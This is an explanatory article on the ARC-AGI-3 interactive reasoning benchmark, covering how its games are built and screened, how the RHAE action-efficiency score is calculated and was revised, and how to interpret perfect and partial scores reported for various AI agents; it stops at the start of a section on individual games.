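# Claims of solving interactive reasoning games: how to verify them and what partial completion shows

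## What is an interactive reasoning game, and what can "solved" mean?

An interactive reasoning game is a small video game, with no stated rules or goal, used to test AI systems. The player has to work out from the screen what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The leading collection of such games is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation (ARC Prize for short) is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024. In the two earlier, static tests in the series, the solver studied a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. In an interactive game, the player has to gather evidence by making moves, which an observer can count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) treats that count as a measure of intelligence, because it reflects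 how efficiently a player turns information into a working strategy.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. As of 24 July, the best score that ARC Prize had measured itself was 30.16%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). On 21 August NVIDIA (2026) announced a score of 100% for AVO, an agent that also ran on Claude Opus 5 and had won all 183 levels of 25 games. Four days later Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported the same score on the same levels for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

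All three numbers can be right, because they come from different games and from different software around the model. In two of the three cases, the agent's builders also announced its score. Knowing what the games are like and how ARC Prize divides them up helps show how much this matters.

### The format

An ARC-AGI-3 game (ARC Prize also calls it an environment) shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each such grid is called a frame. The player sends an action, and the game returns the next frame or a short run of frames that animates the change. The game doesn't change again until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. An AI system receives the grid as numbers from 0 to 15, one for each cell.

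A game has at most seven actions, five of which are keys. ARC Prize's documentation maps four of the keys to up, down, left and right. The fifth varies by game and might rotate an object or attach one thing to another. Of the other two actions, one undoes the last move, in games that support it, and the other clicks a single cell at coordinates the player supplies. Most of the puzzle is working out what these actions do. With each frame the player learns which actions the game accepts, but if clicking is one of them, the player isn't told which of the 4,096 cells will respond. The player can also reset, which normally restarts the current level.

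Only moves sent to the game count as actions. A system can reason at length between moves, or write and run a program to analyse what it has seen, without adding to its action count.

Players get hardly any instructions. On the start screen of the 2025 preview, ARC Prize told human players, "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." It gave the models it tested at launch a prompt of a few sentences, telling them that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to format a reply.

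Each game has at least six levels in a fixed order, and the 25 games that NVIDIA's agent played average a little over seven. The designers make the first level easy so that it serves as a tutorial without words. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who got through level 2 without understanding it is likely to struggle at level 5.

The game ls20, which anyone can play, is an example. (The games have four-character codes for names so that the names give nothing away.) A newcomer sees a map made of coloured cells, presses a key, and something moves. The newcomer doesn't yet know the task, which ARC Prize describes as carrying a symbol across the map to a matching one, after the symbol has gone through various transformations. A player's write-up of the preview version, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, adds that the symbol must match its target in colour, shape and rotation,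 and that the player has three lives and must arrive before running out of energy. No label on the screen states any of this, so the newcomer must compare one frame with the next to discover which object the keys steer, that there is a target, how the two symbols differ, how to change one of them, and that the time for doing so is limited.

Luck can help a player win, at least at the start. The foundation calculates that a player who presses keys at random has a probability of exactly 1 in 355 of winning the first level of ls20.

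### How the games are built and screened

ARC Prize ran an in-house studio to produce the games, and the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the design rules. A game may draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations that people bring to any scene: that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have symmetries and an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The rules exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They are meant to keep a system from winning through facts it has read.

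A game also has to be new. It should not resemble existing video games or the studio's other games. To compare its own games with each other, the studio used a test based on program length. Suppose game A and game B can each be solved by a separate 100-line program. If somebody can write a single program of 100 lines or fewer that solves both, the two games probably share most of their logic, and the studio took this as a sign that they were not distinct enough. The test is rough because it depends on how good the programs are, but it gives "novel" a definite meaning that a designer can apply.

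Some games in the 2025 preview could be beaten by little more than persistent button-pressing. The winning entry in that year's competition was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture, and it took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. For the full benchmark, the foundation therefore ran programs that made up to a million random moves in a game, and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. A second check maps the game's distinct states and the valid actions that lead from one to the next, then uses the map to estimate how often random play would win. The foundation accepted a level only if this estimate was no more than 1 in 10,000. The first level of ls20 is far over that limit, presumably because the designers tolerate lucky wins on tutorial levels.

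In the final selection step, about ten members of the public tried each game without instructions or having seen it before. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them had independently completed all its levels. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, of which 135 ended up in the benchmark.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this screening. It means that at least two people beat every game, and "typically five or more" did, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It does not mean that any one person has beaten all 135 games, or that an ordinary person beats every game they try. If five out of ten is typical, a good share of human attempts fail.

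### Which games, which software, whose measurement

ARC Prize splits the 135 games into three sets. The public set has 25, which anyone can download, play and take apart. The semi-private set has 55 unpublished games, and the foundation uses it to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces. That means sending the games to outside companies, which must agree not to retain the data; the "semi" acknowledges that something could still leak. The fully private set, another 55 unpublished games, serves the ARC Prize competition, where entries run offline. Games that neither a system nor its designers could see before the test are held-out games, and the two private sets exist to supply them. (ARC Prize originally described the public games as the easier ones and now calls them harder than the semi-private set.)

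The AVO case also depends on the distinction between a model and an agent. A model such as Claude Opus 5 takes in text or images and produces text. To play a game, it needs software, called a harness, that passes it each frame, stores what it has learned, perhaps lets it run code, and sends its chosen moves to the game. The agent is the model and the harness together. The harness can determine the outcome. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

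ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses and reports the results separately. The Standard harness is minimal, is the same for every provider, and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations, much as OpenAI's harness did.

How much a score shows also depends on who measured it. Here, a verified score is one that ARC Prize measured itself on held-out games. A self-reported score comes from the system's makers, and ARC Prize has not rerun it. Outside developers post their results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the public set and are self-reported by default. Bedi uses "verified" in a different sense when he describes his 100% as "verified by an official ARC scorecard". A scorecard is the record that ARC Prize's server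 keeps of the actions played and the score they earned. It is good evidence that the agent made those moves, but not of how the agent came to know which moves to make, and a score on a public game is still not a held-out result.

### Five things "solved" can mean

No single number measures how much an entry has won. In the 2025 preview competition, an entry called Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%, while another, Fluxonian, completed only 5 and scored 8.04%. The score rewards using fewer actions, and Fluxonian used about a ninth as many as Blind Squirrel. After this, ARC Prize decided to distinguish between levels completed, games completed, and score.

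Add the question of which games were played, and the claims that people make with the word "solved" come to five, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The agent won some levels.
2. The agent won every level of every public game.
3. The agent won every public game and needed no more actions than a proficient first-time human player.
4. The agent won held-out games on first contact.
5. The ability behind the wins is general, so that it would also serve on new problems of other kinds.

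The step from 2 to 3 is a matter of counting. A score of 100% on the public set meets both, because an agent can reach it only by completing every level in about as many actions as a human, or fewer. NVIDIA's and Bedi's results therefore belong at 3.

Getting from claim 3 to claim 4 is much harder. ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that humans had made, which fully satisfies claim 3 without any reasoning. This is an extreme case of what *ARC-AGI-3* calls task-specific overfitting, where success depends on knowledge of the particular games in the test. Nothing in NVIDIA's account suggests that AVO works this way, but the score would be the same if it did, so distinguishing AVO from such a program requires evidence about the run.

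Claude Opus 5's 30.16% is an incomplete score, but it comes from held-out games, so unlike a perfect score on public games, it bears on claim 4. It may be stronger evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar game than 100% on games that have been open to inspection for months. NVIDIA presents its work as lifting the model "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". If that baseline is the verified score, as the figures suggest, both the harness and the games changed between the two results, and the two numbers alone do not show how much each change contributed to the rise.

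Claim 4 soon came within reach. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness and a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness. Whether Astra has "solved" the held-out games therefore depends on which harness one considers fair. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a provider adapter, while the winning entry in the offline competition had scored 72.56%.

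Evidence for claim 5 has to come at least partly from outside the 135 games. A developer could train a system on many home-made games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, and it might then do well on held-out games without improving at anything else. The technical report calls this domain-specific overfitting. Hiding the test games does not prevent it, because the preparation targets the kind of game and not the individual one. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, while most tasks people would want a general ability for have neither.

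## How are an agent's moves turned into a score?

ARC Prize counts the actions an agent took to win each level and compares that count with the number people needed when they first played it. It calls the result Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Claude Opus 5's 30.16% is a RHAE score, so it doesn't mean the model won 30% of the games or levels.

### The formula

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* builds the score up from single levels. For each level the agent has won, let h be the human baseline, which is roughly what a middling successful player needed, and let a be the agent's own count. Then:

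> level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that matches the baseline on a level scores 1. If it takes twice as many actions it scores 0.25, and if it takes ten times as many it scores 0.01. A level it hasn't won scores 0, however close it came. An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, which reaches its maximum when the agent saves about 7% of the actions. This cap keeps one unusual level from outweighing the rest. Without it, an agent that found a way to win a level with a 20-action baseline in 2 actions would score 100 on that level.

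ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ a good deal in length. Level 6 of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than 5, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*. If ARC Prize added up the actions for the whole game, a small inefficiency on level 6 would affect the score more than everything the agent did on level 1.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the last level is worth 6/21 of the score (29%) and the first, a tutorial, is worth 1/21 (5%). An agent may win an early level by chance, but later levels usually take some understanding of the game.

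There is also a ceiling. A game score can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to the levels the agent has won. Without this rule, an agent that won five levels out of six a little faster than the baseline would score 82%, although those five levels carry only 71% of the weight. For a game with n levels, of which the agent has won the first k with level scores s₁ to sₖ:

> game score = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + k·sₖ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n), up to a maximum of (1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

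The total is the unweighted average of the game scores, written as a percentage, so a ten-level game counts the same as a six-level one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent plays a six-level game. It wins level 1 in the same number of actions as the human baseline, level 2 in 1.5 times as many, level 3 in twice as many and level 4 in three times as many. It never wins level 5.

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions ÷ human baseline | Level score | Weight × level score |
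|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 5 | not won | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | not reached | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | | | 3.083 |

The game score is 3.083 ÷ 21, or 14.7%. The agent has won two thirds of the levels, and its highest possible score is 10/21, or 47.6%.

If every level counted equally and ARC Prize didn't square the ratio, this agent would score 41.7%. Weighting the levels lowers that to 24.6%, and squaring the ratio lowers it further to 14.7%. If the agent had also won levels 5 and 6 at three times the human count, it would have finished the game and scored 20.5%.

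A real agent has reached the exact ceiling in this example. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes DreamTeam, a system in which several language models share the work of playing. In one run on the six-level game r11l, it scored 47.62% (10/21) by winning four levels about as efficiently as a person, or better. In another run with the same settings, it also won the last two levels and scored 88.62%. So winning four levels out of six can be worth 14.7% or 47.6%, depending only on the number of actions.

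### Which actions count

According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), resets count as actions, so when an agent loses a level and then completes it on another try, the actions from both attempts count against its score.

Thinking and running programs between moves don't count against an agent's score, so an agent can write a simulation of the game and test plans in it. DreamTeam does this before making a real move. If the simulation is accurate, an agent can test thousands of moves there and play only the best ten in the real game. Human players can also think ahead without penalty, but they have to do it in their heads.

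*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system might economise on, and calls the choice to fold them all into the action count an "opinionated decision". The case for counting actions is that an observer can count them for both people and machines, and that a system which tries everything blindly will use a lot of them. But RHAE measures how much of the game an agent had to see before it won, and very little of how much processing it did on what it saw. ARC Prize plots the financial cost of its own runs on a separate axis.

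In those runs ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human baseline on a level, because long runs are expensive. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level won at that pace would earn only 4%. That is true of the level itself. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so a model that runs out of actions on level 2 also loses its chance at levels 3 to 6, which carry 86% of the weight in a six-level game. The effect is negligible only if a model that was so slow on level 2 would have been slow, or stuck, on the later levels too. (The cut-off also rules out one of the report's own illustrations, in which an agent takes 100 actions on a 10-action level and scores 1%. In an official run it would have to stop at 50.)

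### Where the human baseline comes from

The baselines come from paid sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, where ARC Prize screened its games. The technical report counts 2,893 attempts by 486 participants, while a later post by ARC Prize gives 458 participants. Each participant played about nine games in a session, with one attempt at each. ARC Prize asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and ended the attempt after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes (8.1 for successful attempts and 5.9 for the rest).

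Two exclusion rules may have made the human record look better. ARC Prize didn't count a session of 30 actions or fewer as an attempt, so people who gave up almost at once don't appear as failures. It also excluded the sessions of a small group who rushed through the games with little effort, often abandoning hard games to get to more easy ones. ARC Prize thinks this group misunderstood the $5 bonus for finishing a game.

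More than 1,200 people had played the 2025 preview online, but ARC Prize decided not to base its standard on their runs. Some of them may have practised anonymously before logging in, so their recorded runs might not have been their first.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the "upper median" number of actions taken by the people who won it. This is the middle action count among the winners, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of winners is even. With four winners, for example, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

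The ranking excludes people who failed the level. On the game sp80, only 2 of 12 players won the last level, so by this rule the slower of those two sets the baseline. Because ARC Prize picks a player separately for each level, the baselines for a whole game may not match any one person's run.

### The revision of April 2026

The scoring rules changed twice in 2026. In the 2025 preview competition, the level score was based on the plain ratio of human to agent actions. On 9 March 2026, shortly before the full launch, ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring and the level weights to its public scoring software. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and each level's score was capped at 100%.

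On 14 April ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level to 115%. It changed the baseline to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information to choose well, and a wrong choice put the lowest action count out of reach. When scores are measured against one unusually good run, a single unlucky choice like that can dominate a player's score. ARC Prize raised the maximum because, under the old one, a fast level could never make up for a slow one, so a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish below 100%. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

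The new baseline, the upper median player, is more lenient than the old one, the second-best player, only on levels that at least four people won. With two or three winners, they are the same person. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished, so both rules pick the same rank on the last level, which carries the most weight.

ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 public games on the same day, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). *Workspace Optimization* finds that the human baselines for these games rose from a total of 9,215 actions to 10,253, or 11.3%. The baselines for single games changed much more, from a 62% rise for sc25 to a 36% fall for su15. The paper treats the totals as a rough sign of how the games themselves had changed, though moving from the second-best player to the median would also tend to raise them. Either way, scores from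 before and after 14 April are not on the same scale.

Since the revision, an agent can score 100% without matching the human baseline's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as requiring this. *Witness* (2026), which presents another puzzle benchmark that has adopted RHAE, points out that using fewer actions on one level can now offset using more on another, though it can't make up for a level the agent failed to win. In a six-level game, an agent that earns the full 1.15 on levels 1 to 5 can use 26% more actions than the baseline on level 6 and still score 100%.

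ARC Prize has published two versions of the scoring rule, which allow different amounts of slack. The documentation squares the ratio and then caps the result at 1.15. The equation in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could be worth up to 1.15², or 1.32. Under that second version, the agent in the last example could take 2.27 times as many actions as the baseline on level 6 and still get a perfect score.

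The report's equation is almost certainly a mistake. The report's text gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, and the release notes for the scoring software apply that cap to the score rather than to the ratio. Researchers who build agents for the benchmark also square the ratio before applying the cap. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in this order and reports results from the official scorer, *OPINE-World* (2026) identifies it as the formula behind ARC Prize's scorecards, and *Schema* (2026) uses the same order.

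### An ancestor in robotics

RHAE resembles Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 for robots and simulated agents navigating to a target. An agent scores 0 if it doesn't reach the target. If it does, its score is the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the route it took, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all trials.

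Like SPL, RHAE requires success first and then scales the score by efficiency, but it compares the agent with first-time players rather than with the best possible route. SPL's standard makes sense when the agent knows what it is looking for. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, nobody knows that at the start, and even an excellent player needs some moves to find out. For each level, the technical report compares the fewest moves a fully informed player needs with the best first-time play, and attributes the difference to exploring and learning. By using first-time players as the standard, ARC Prize avoids penalizing an agent for exploration that no newcomer could skip.

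SPL has no squaring, no level weights and no bonus for beating the standard. When critics attacked ARC Prize's metric at launch, Chollet defended it partly by pointing to SPL and calling this kind of formula fairly standard. That defense supports the general idea, but most of the objections were to the parts ARC Prize had added.

### Objections to the metric

The squaring drew the most complaints. A player who needs 13 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 59% on that level, which seems harsh for a small difference. Critics added that ARC Prize's prompt told the models to win but didn't mention using few actions. Chollet replied that the metric is meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. The technical report adds that without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which ARC Prize considers too much.

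These reasons support a stiff penalty, but not squaring in particular. The complaint about the prompt is weaker than it looks, because the human players earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing extra for finishing it in fewer moves. Squaring also matters less for a claim of 100% than for a mid-range score, since an agent that matches the baseline scores 1 with or without it.

The other main criticism at launch was that it was misleading to use the second-best player as the baseline for "human performance". This meant the second-best of the ten or so people who had tried each game, though some critics thought it meant the second-best of 486. Chollet argued that even these players were well short of optimal and that most of the people complaining would beat them. ARC Prize nevertheless changed the baseline to the median a few weeks later.

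*momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post written after the revision, objects that the baseline is still very noisy because it may be close to the best possible play on some levels and far from it on others. Such noise is almost unavoidable with ten players per game, several of whom drop out. An agent that plays two games equally well can therefore get quite different scores for them. Averaging over 25 or 55 games should smooth out some of this, but the score for a single game deserves little weight.

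Some critics also objected that the players were paid volunteers who had signed up to solve puzzles. Chollet answered that many of them were unemployed or underemployed, and that plenty of AI benchmarks compare models with people who have PhDs. The technical report describes the players as members of the public who weren't selected for special skills. That seems a fair reply about recruitment, but the stronger selection happens afterwards, when ARC Prize computes the baseline for each level from only the players who won it.

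This selection caused the dispute over whether "humans score 100%". ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, the web page for one of the public games, lists "Humans" at 100%, but in the study, 5 of the 14 people who tried that game finished it. Across all 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's published table.

Even human play that wins every level doesn't quite reach 100%. On its community leaderboard, ARC Prize lists its own "Human Intelligence Harness" entry at 95.3% on the public games. This is apparently the program that replays human moves, which is given a perfect score in the technical report. Bedi likewise gives a "human baseline" of 95.4, with all 183 levels won. The scores probably fall short because the baselines for a game come from different people. Even a very good complete run will probably include a level or two on which the player was slower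 than the median, and the bonus from the other levels doesn't always make up for it.

An average human attempt would score far below ARC Prize's 100%. momom2 estimates 40% to 80%, based on human results read off the technical report's graphs with help from an AI model. The published table allows a rough check, because for five of the public games it shows how many levels each of exactly ten players won. That is enough to calculate each player's ceiling, the score they would have earned by matching the baseline on every level they won. The average ceiling over these 50 attempts is 67%, with game averages ranging from 44% on ka59 to 100% on r11l. Many players must have been slower than the baseline, so the true average for these games must be below 67%.

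momom2 raises the opposite objection about the top of the scale, that the maximum score hides superhuman play. For example, Bedi lists two runs that both scored 100.00, although one took 7,891 actions and the other 7,189. Both runs covered all 25 games in far fewer actions than the human baselines, which add up to 10,253 for just the 15 games that ARC Prize updated in April. However, the agent began both runs with notes from its own earlier play, so the comparison with first-time players isn't fair. To show differences between runs with the maximum score, *VISTA* reports the total number of actions next to the score, and *Witness* reports a version of RHAE with no maximum and a comparison against the shortest possible solution.

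## What does an incomplete result show?

An agent can score 50% by playing half the games as efficiently as a person and getting nowhere in the rest. Another agent can score 50% by finishing every game while taking 1.41 times as many actions as the human baseline on each level, because the score squares the ratio and (1 ÷ 1.41)² is about a half. The first agent can't learn half of the games at all. The second can learn all of them and is a bit slow. Low scores are just as ambiguous, as these examples for a set of six-level games show:

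| What the agent does | Levels won | Games finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays half the games at the human baseline, wins nothing in the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wins every level with 1.41 times the human actions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Wins the first four levels of every game at the human baseline | 67% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Wins the first level of every game at the human baseline | 17% | 0% | 4.8% |
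| Wins every level with 4.58 times the human actions | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |

The number of games finished is enough to tell the first two agents apart, and also the last two. The third and fourth agents both finish no games, so telling them apart requires the number of levels won. Judging how efficiently an agent played requires the number of actions it took on each level, compared with the human baseline for that level. With all three breakdowns, a reader can usually work out what kind of play produced a total.

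Real results are rarely as regular as those in the table. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games, but its progress was uneven. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it won three levels of one game, dc22, and made no progress on tr87, a game in which most models make some progress. An agent with more even progress could get a roughly similar score. The games average more than seven levels, so an agent that won only the first level of each, at the human baseline, would score 3.5%.

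### Winning levels by search

The 2025 preview competition produced the widest gaps between levels won and score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* describes it as a contest to complete the most levels across three private games. The games had 25 levels in total. StochasticGoose, built by Dries Smit at the research lab Tufa Labs, came first with 18 levels (72%) and a score of 12.58%. Will Dick's Blind Squirrel came second with 13 levels and a score of 6.71%.

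Further down the table, an entry that often crashed won a single level in 79 actions and scored 3.70%, while another won 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, according to ARC Prize. (At the time every level in a game had the same weight. One level of a nine-level game, won at the human baseline, was worth 1/27 of a three-game total, which is exactly 3.70%.)

Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes how StochasticGoose uses a small neural network to estimate, from the current frame, the probability that pressing each key or clicking each cell will change the picture. The agent then picks an action at random, favouring those with a high estimate, and adds the outcome to its training data. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned where clicking worked. It deleted its data and reset the network at each new level, so it could not have been building up an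 understanding of the game from one level to the next.

Blind Squirrel kept a map in which each distinct frame was a point and each action was a line from one frame to the next. It pruned actions that changed nothing or led back in a circle. When it won a level, it labelled that level's frames with their distance from the win and trained a second small network on them to predict which moves were likely to bring it closer to the next win. This is a little closer to learning the game, since the network applies what it learned on one level to the next, but the agent still had no model of the rules.

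*ARC-AGI-3* describes both as "informed search", which tries as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. Smit describes his own solution similarly in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), saying it was "basically just to brute force actions" and that he had two weeks to get the best score he could. He adds that ARC Prize also blocked this method when it later hardened the games. In the preview, a useless action left the whole frame unchanged, including the bar showing the time remaining. In the full benchmark, the bar moves even after a useless action, so a change in the frame no longer marks an action as useful.

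A program can win some levels without understanding the game. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested an agent that chose actions at random, up to 4,000 per game. It won 6 levels of the private preview games, while the best entry based on a language model, which had about the same number of moves, won 5.

They then tested their own method, which learns nothing. It divides the frame into patches of a single colour, first tries the patches that look most like buttons, and remembers which actions it has tried from which frame. When it has nothing new to try in the current frame, it takes the shortest known route to a frame where it does. This works because the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Over five long runs, it won a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six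 preview games. It won all nine levels of the private game as66 in every run, though several later levels typically took over a thousand moves each. On ls20 it never got past level 2, because the number of possible situations had grown too large to search.

So even a finished game can be the product of search. A win is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a player without it would probably have failed in that many moves. By that test, 18 levels in 255,964 actions is weak evidence, and the 12.58% gives a fairer impression of StochasticGoose than the 72%. A bug can also make a method look worse than it is. When Rudakov and colleagues entered the competition, a bug made their program loop, and it won 12 private levels, while the repaired version won a median of 16.

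### The launch scores

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Frontier AI scores 0.26%." *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, gives the launch scores on the semi-private set as 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for a beta version of Grok 4.20. The Decoder had earlier reported 0.25%, 0.37%, 0.26% and 0.00% for the same models. A change in scoring rules between the two reports may explain the differences. Opus 4.6 is first on one list and third on the other, so the order is weak evidence of which model is better.

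These scores are now only of historical interest, but they are easy to misread. On six-level games, an agent would score about 0.5% if it won only the first level of one game in ten, matching the human baseline for actions. It would score the same if it won only the first level of every game, using 3.1 times as many actions as the baseline. Both agents do poorly, but the second has worked out how to win a level in every game. A total below 1% does show that the model was not winning later levels at anything like a human pace, except perhaps in a game or two.

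The prompt may also have held some of the models back. A model could carry only its own reply from one turn to the next, and ARC Prize noticed that the GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, tended to reply with only the name of an action. They would then have started each turn with hardly any record of their earlier reasoning. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to say explicitly that the reply would carry over. It did not retest the six models it had already measured because it estimated that would cost $40,000.

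### What the models were thinking

A low total score doesn't show where a model went wrong, but a replay alongside the model's reasoning sometimes does. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of two newer models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The replays came from the public games, which the foundation can discuss openly.

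The foundation first wrote a correct strategy for each game. It had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare each model's reasoning with that strategy and look for where the reasoning diverged from it. The foundation then looked for patterns across games, and after that across the two models, and a person checked the findings. The foundation found three kinds of error.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by step 4 and the key that applied the paint by step 6, but it never connected the two and scored 0%. In cn04, it found the right procedure at step 23, which was to rotate a shape and then place it, but it wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap.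 By step 60, it was following a nonexistent sign of progress in the top row of the screen.

The second kind of error came from what the models already knew. Designing the games to be new evidently didn't stop the models from repeatedly mistaking them for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash. GPT-5.5 mistook the symbol-matching game ls20 for the brick-breaking game Breakout and spent its moves testing things that would make sense in Breakout.

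The third error matters most for reading partial results, because in these cases the model won a level while misunderstanding the game. On ka59, Opus 4.7 won level 1 in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that clicking teleported the character it controlled, but level 1 was forgiving enough that the mistake made no difference. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push things, and Opus kept clicking targets to "fill" them until the run ended. Its score for the game was 2.04%. The first level of a seven-level game carries 1/28 of the weight, so Opus must have earned 57% of the credit for level 1, which means it took 1.3 times as many actions as the human baseline. A model can therefore win a level at close to human speed with a false theory of the game, at least when it is a tutorial level.

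The other example, ar25, is harder to interpret. In this game, moving one object makes another move in mirror image. ARC Prize wrote in May that Opus 4.7 had read the mirrored movement correctly by step 4 and then won level 1. A month later, in a comparison with Opus 4.8, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had probed its way through the level in 136 actions and "never verbalized the rule", while Opus 4.8 had stated the rule by frame 5 and won in 24 actions. The later account fits the score better. Opus 4.7 got 0.15% for the game, which, if it won only level 1, means it took about 4.3 times as many actions as the human baseline. Perhaps it did see the mirror effect early but failed to use it. But ARC Prize's two accounts of the same model are nearly opposite, which is a reason for some caution about the rest of the study.

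ARC Prize didn't publish a count of how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation reran it in a special mode that asked it to explain itself, which may well have changed how it played.

With those reservations, the two models failed in different ways, which their scores of 0.18% and 0.43% don't show. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it with confidence, often when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 came up with more theories, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. On ar25 it named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize calls the first problem "wrong compression" and the second a failure to compress. The remedies would presumably be different, since Opus 4.7 needs to question its theories sooner, while GPT-5.5 needs to pick one and test it.

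Opus 4.8, a stronger model, also made the third kind of error. On dc22, Opus 4.7 had used 295 actions and 17 resets without finding out which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 won three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted each other. It had clearly made progress, but it got stuck after winning in much the same way as on ka59.

### Reading a score of 36%

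On the day of the launch, the AI company Symbolica announced a far higher self-reported score of 36.08% on the 25 public games, for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 (*From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). One copy of the model directs others, which play and report back in short summaries. The agent won 113 of 182 levels (62%) and finished 7 of the games (28%).

People mix up three percentages that describe the same run: the score, the share of levels completed and the share of games finished. In the podcast, a member of the Tufa Labs team warns that a score of 36% might mislead, because such a system solves "way more of the games" than that, perhaps a half to two thirds, and loses points for being inefficient. He probably had Symbolica's result in mind. If so, his estimate is right for levels, but the agent finished fewer than 36% of the games.

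Symbolica also published the score for each game. The agent scored above 65% on eight of the 25 games and below 10% on another eight. The median score was 23.85%, on s5i5. The eight best games supplied about two thirds of the total, so 36% is a poor guide to how the agent will do on any particular game.

The individual games show several ways of losing points:

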